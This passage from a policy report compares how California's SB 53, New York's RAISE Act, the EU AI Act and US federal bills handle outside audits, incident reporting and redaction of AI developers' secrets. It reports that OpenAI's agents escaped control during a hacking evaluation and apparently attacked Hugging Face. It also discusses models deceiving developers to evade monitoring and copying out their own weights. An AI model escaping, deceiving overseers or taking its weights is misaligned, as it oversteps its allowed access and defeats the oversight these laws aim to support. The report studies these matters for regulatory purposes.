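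SB 53, however, does not require an outside audit or give auditors any right of access. When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. It could lawfully report that they were not involved at all, though that would be embarrassing. The developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services regular confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of models. State officials may therefore learn about models that Transluce, under its agreement with OpenAI, cannot discuss in public.

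The developer may redact the documents it publishes where necessary to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without defeating the purpose of the redaction, and must keep the original text for five years.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53. Large developers will have to publish their safety protocols and report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most reports in California. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. Like SB 53, the Act does not require an outside audit. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 let the attorney general ask for a developer's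 safety protocol with no redactions except those required by federal law, a useful provision that SB 53 lacks.

Two other California bills, neither of which became law in 2025, concern auditors. In its 2025 form, SB 813 would let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI developers, and certification would give a developer some protection against lawsuits. That protection would be an incentive to give auditors access, although each body would presumably decide how much access it needed. AB 1405, as the state Assembly passed it in 2025, would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and would let the public report auditors' misconduct, but it would not give auditors access to models.

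### Why the Hugging Face attack did not count

Goyal and colleagues write that the July attack on Hugging Face did not trigger mandatory reporting under SB 53, because the law requires developers to report only "critical safety incidents". The definition has four parts:

| What counts under SB 53 | The Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or changes to them or theft of them, that results in death or bodily injury | No reported death or injury |
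| Harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident | No reported harm on that scale |
| Loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury | OpenAI lost control of its agents, but there were no reported injuries |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour | Open to argument |

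The first three parts depend on how much harm followed. If the same agents had broken into a hospital and a patient had died, the third part would have applied, even though the failure at OpenAI would have been the same. A law meant to warn of such failures would have to cover the escape itself, whether or not it caused harm.

The fourth part comes closest. The statute makes an exception only for evaluations designed to elicit the deception, which is narrower than Goyal and colleagues' summary of the definition as covering behaviour "outside of an evaluation". The agents were taking part in an evaluation when they escaped, but OpenAI was testing their ability to hack, so a regulator could argue that the exception did not apply. The regulator would still have to show that the agents had deceived OpenAI and that this demonstrated a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and what counts as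 "materially" greater could easily be disputed.

The developer answers that question first, because it decides whether to file a report. Members of the public can also report a suspected incident to the Office of Emergency Services. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack before OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible, so OpenAI could hardly have kept it secret. The gap in the law would matter more for an escape that harmed nobody outside the company, since the developer might then be the only one who knew.

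The EU's Code covers more incidents. Under it, developers should report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days, even if nobody has died. Such breaches include cyberattacks and cases in which a model copies out its own weights. The Commission has complained that it learned of some cases from newspapers, which suggests that a wider definition does not solve the whole problem, because a company cannot report what it has not noticed.

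### The federal bills

Congress has not passed a law requiring audits of frontier AI companies. Goyal and colleagues still described such requirements as proposals in late November 2026. The most demanding is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. It would set up an evaluation programme in the Department of Energy and forbid companies to deploy an advanced system without taking part. The department could ask for source code, training data and weights. The VET AI Act, first introduced in 2024, would only require NIST to write voluntary guidelines for outside assurance.

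Any bill that does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Its prospects may be better in the next Congress. Uuk cites a *Financial Times* report that Democrats won both chambers in November, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres. Until Congress acts, outside evaluation at the federal level depends on voluntary arrangements such as the White House Accord.

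### Who can overrule a claim that disclosure is dangerous

What a developer may withhold depends on who would receive the information. Under the EU AI Act, a developer generally cannot refuse a lawful request from the Commission because the material is secret, since the Act's confidentiality rules protect the material once the Commission has it. The developer can still dispute how much of it the Commission needs. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) warns that trade-secret claims make the Act harder to enforce, even though Article 78 already protects legitimate secrets.

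Publication is different. The European Commission can overrule a developer's claim of confidentiality, but the procedure exists only for proceedings that may lead to a fine. It has several steps:

1. The Commission can require the company to mark what it considers confidential, justify each claim, supply a redacted version and describe every cut in terms that anyone may read.
2. If the company does not comply, the Commission may treat the material as not confidential.
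3. If the Commission thinks that a passage is not really secret, or that an overriding interest favours disclosure, it tells the company that it intends to disclose it. The company has one week to object.
4. If the company objects, the Commission can issue a reasoned decision that sets a date for disclosure at least a week later. The company could use that week to go to court.

This is the clearest case in these laws of someone other than the developer deciding whether a secret is worth keeping. The company must explain each cut, whereas no published term required OpenAI to do so when it limited METR to 30 quotations from the agents' reasoning. But the Commission might never open a fining case. If an Article 92 evaluation found a serious fault and the developer quickly fixed it, the regulation would provide no similar procedure for deciding what the public may read about the fault.

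A company facing a fine may need to see evidence that the Commission obtained from its competitors. The same rules let the Commission show the unredacted files to named outside lawyers and technical experts, who may not pass the contents on to the company that hired them. The Commission can require them to read the files on its premises. Any of them who takes a job with the company, or with another in the same market, within three years of the investigation's end must tell the Commission and give assurances that they no longer have access to the files. Because this arrangement may one day protect AI developers' own secrets, they could hardly call a similar one unworkable for auditors.

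SB 53 lets the developer decide what to redact. A redaction has to be "necessary", but the Act appoints nobody to check. The attorney general could sue over an unjustified redaction and would presumably demand the original text, so a judge might eventually rule on it, but this would be slow. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, whereas the EU's maximum fine for a company with $20 billion in annual turnover would be $600 million. SB 53's redaction rules apply only to documents that the Act requires the developer to publish, so they don't cover a report that an auditor writes under a private contract.

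The Office of Emergency Services can pass the reports it receives to the governor, the legislature or the federal government, after strongly considering any risk to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity or national security. California's public records law does not apply to the reports, and the office has no comparable power to share them with the public.

Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees the accountants of American public companies. This body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would give final approval to its standards. It would mainly discipline auditors, but a legislature could also let it rule on disputed redactions. It would have the technical knowledge that a court lacks, and unlike the Commission, it would not be bringing the case.

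### What a regulator must protect

A regulator that collects secrets becomes a target for people who want them, so Article 78 of the AI Act limits what authorities may collect as well as what they may reveal. They may request only what is strictly necessary, must have adequate cybersecurity, and must delete the data once they no longer need it. The implementing regulation extends these duties to outside experts, and the Commission must assess an expert's security before the appointment.

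The duty of confidentiality covers more than the developer's interests. According to the European Commission's *Recital 167* page, everyone who applies the Act must also protect public and national security and the Act's effective implementation. Effective implementation includes keeping a regulator's test questions secret, because developers could train their models to pass if the questions leaked. However, Margoni and King point out that Article 78 is subject to the exceptions in EU trade secrets law, which permit some disclosures in the public interest.

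SB 53 is less detailed. It requires the Office of Emergency Services to protect reports on internal use from unauthorised access and to restrict them to staff who need to know. The reports are summaries, so a thief would learn about a developer's risks but could not run its models.

The Commission may end up holding much more, and attackers have recently targeted its systems. Yeni Şafak's *EU Commission confirms AI-generated cyber campaign, no staff-wide breach found* reports that the Commission detected an AI-generated attack on 22 October and temporarily took several applications offline. The Commission said it had no evidence of a widespread breach of staff data, while Politico, citing an EU official, reported that the attackers might have compromised a large amount of personal data. Nobody has reported that they reached developers' files. The attack took place while the AI Office was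 analysing companies' replies about how they prevent theft, and those replies would be useful to a thief.

A breach at the AI Office could expose the safety reports of every company that signed the Code, while a breach at a developer exposes only that company's secrets. A leak of model weights would be even worse. The regulation lets the Commission request access to weights, but access need not mean taking a copy. The Commission would do better to examine them on the developers' own systems unless its new test environments are equally well defended.
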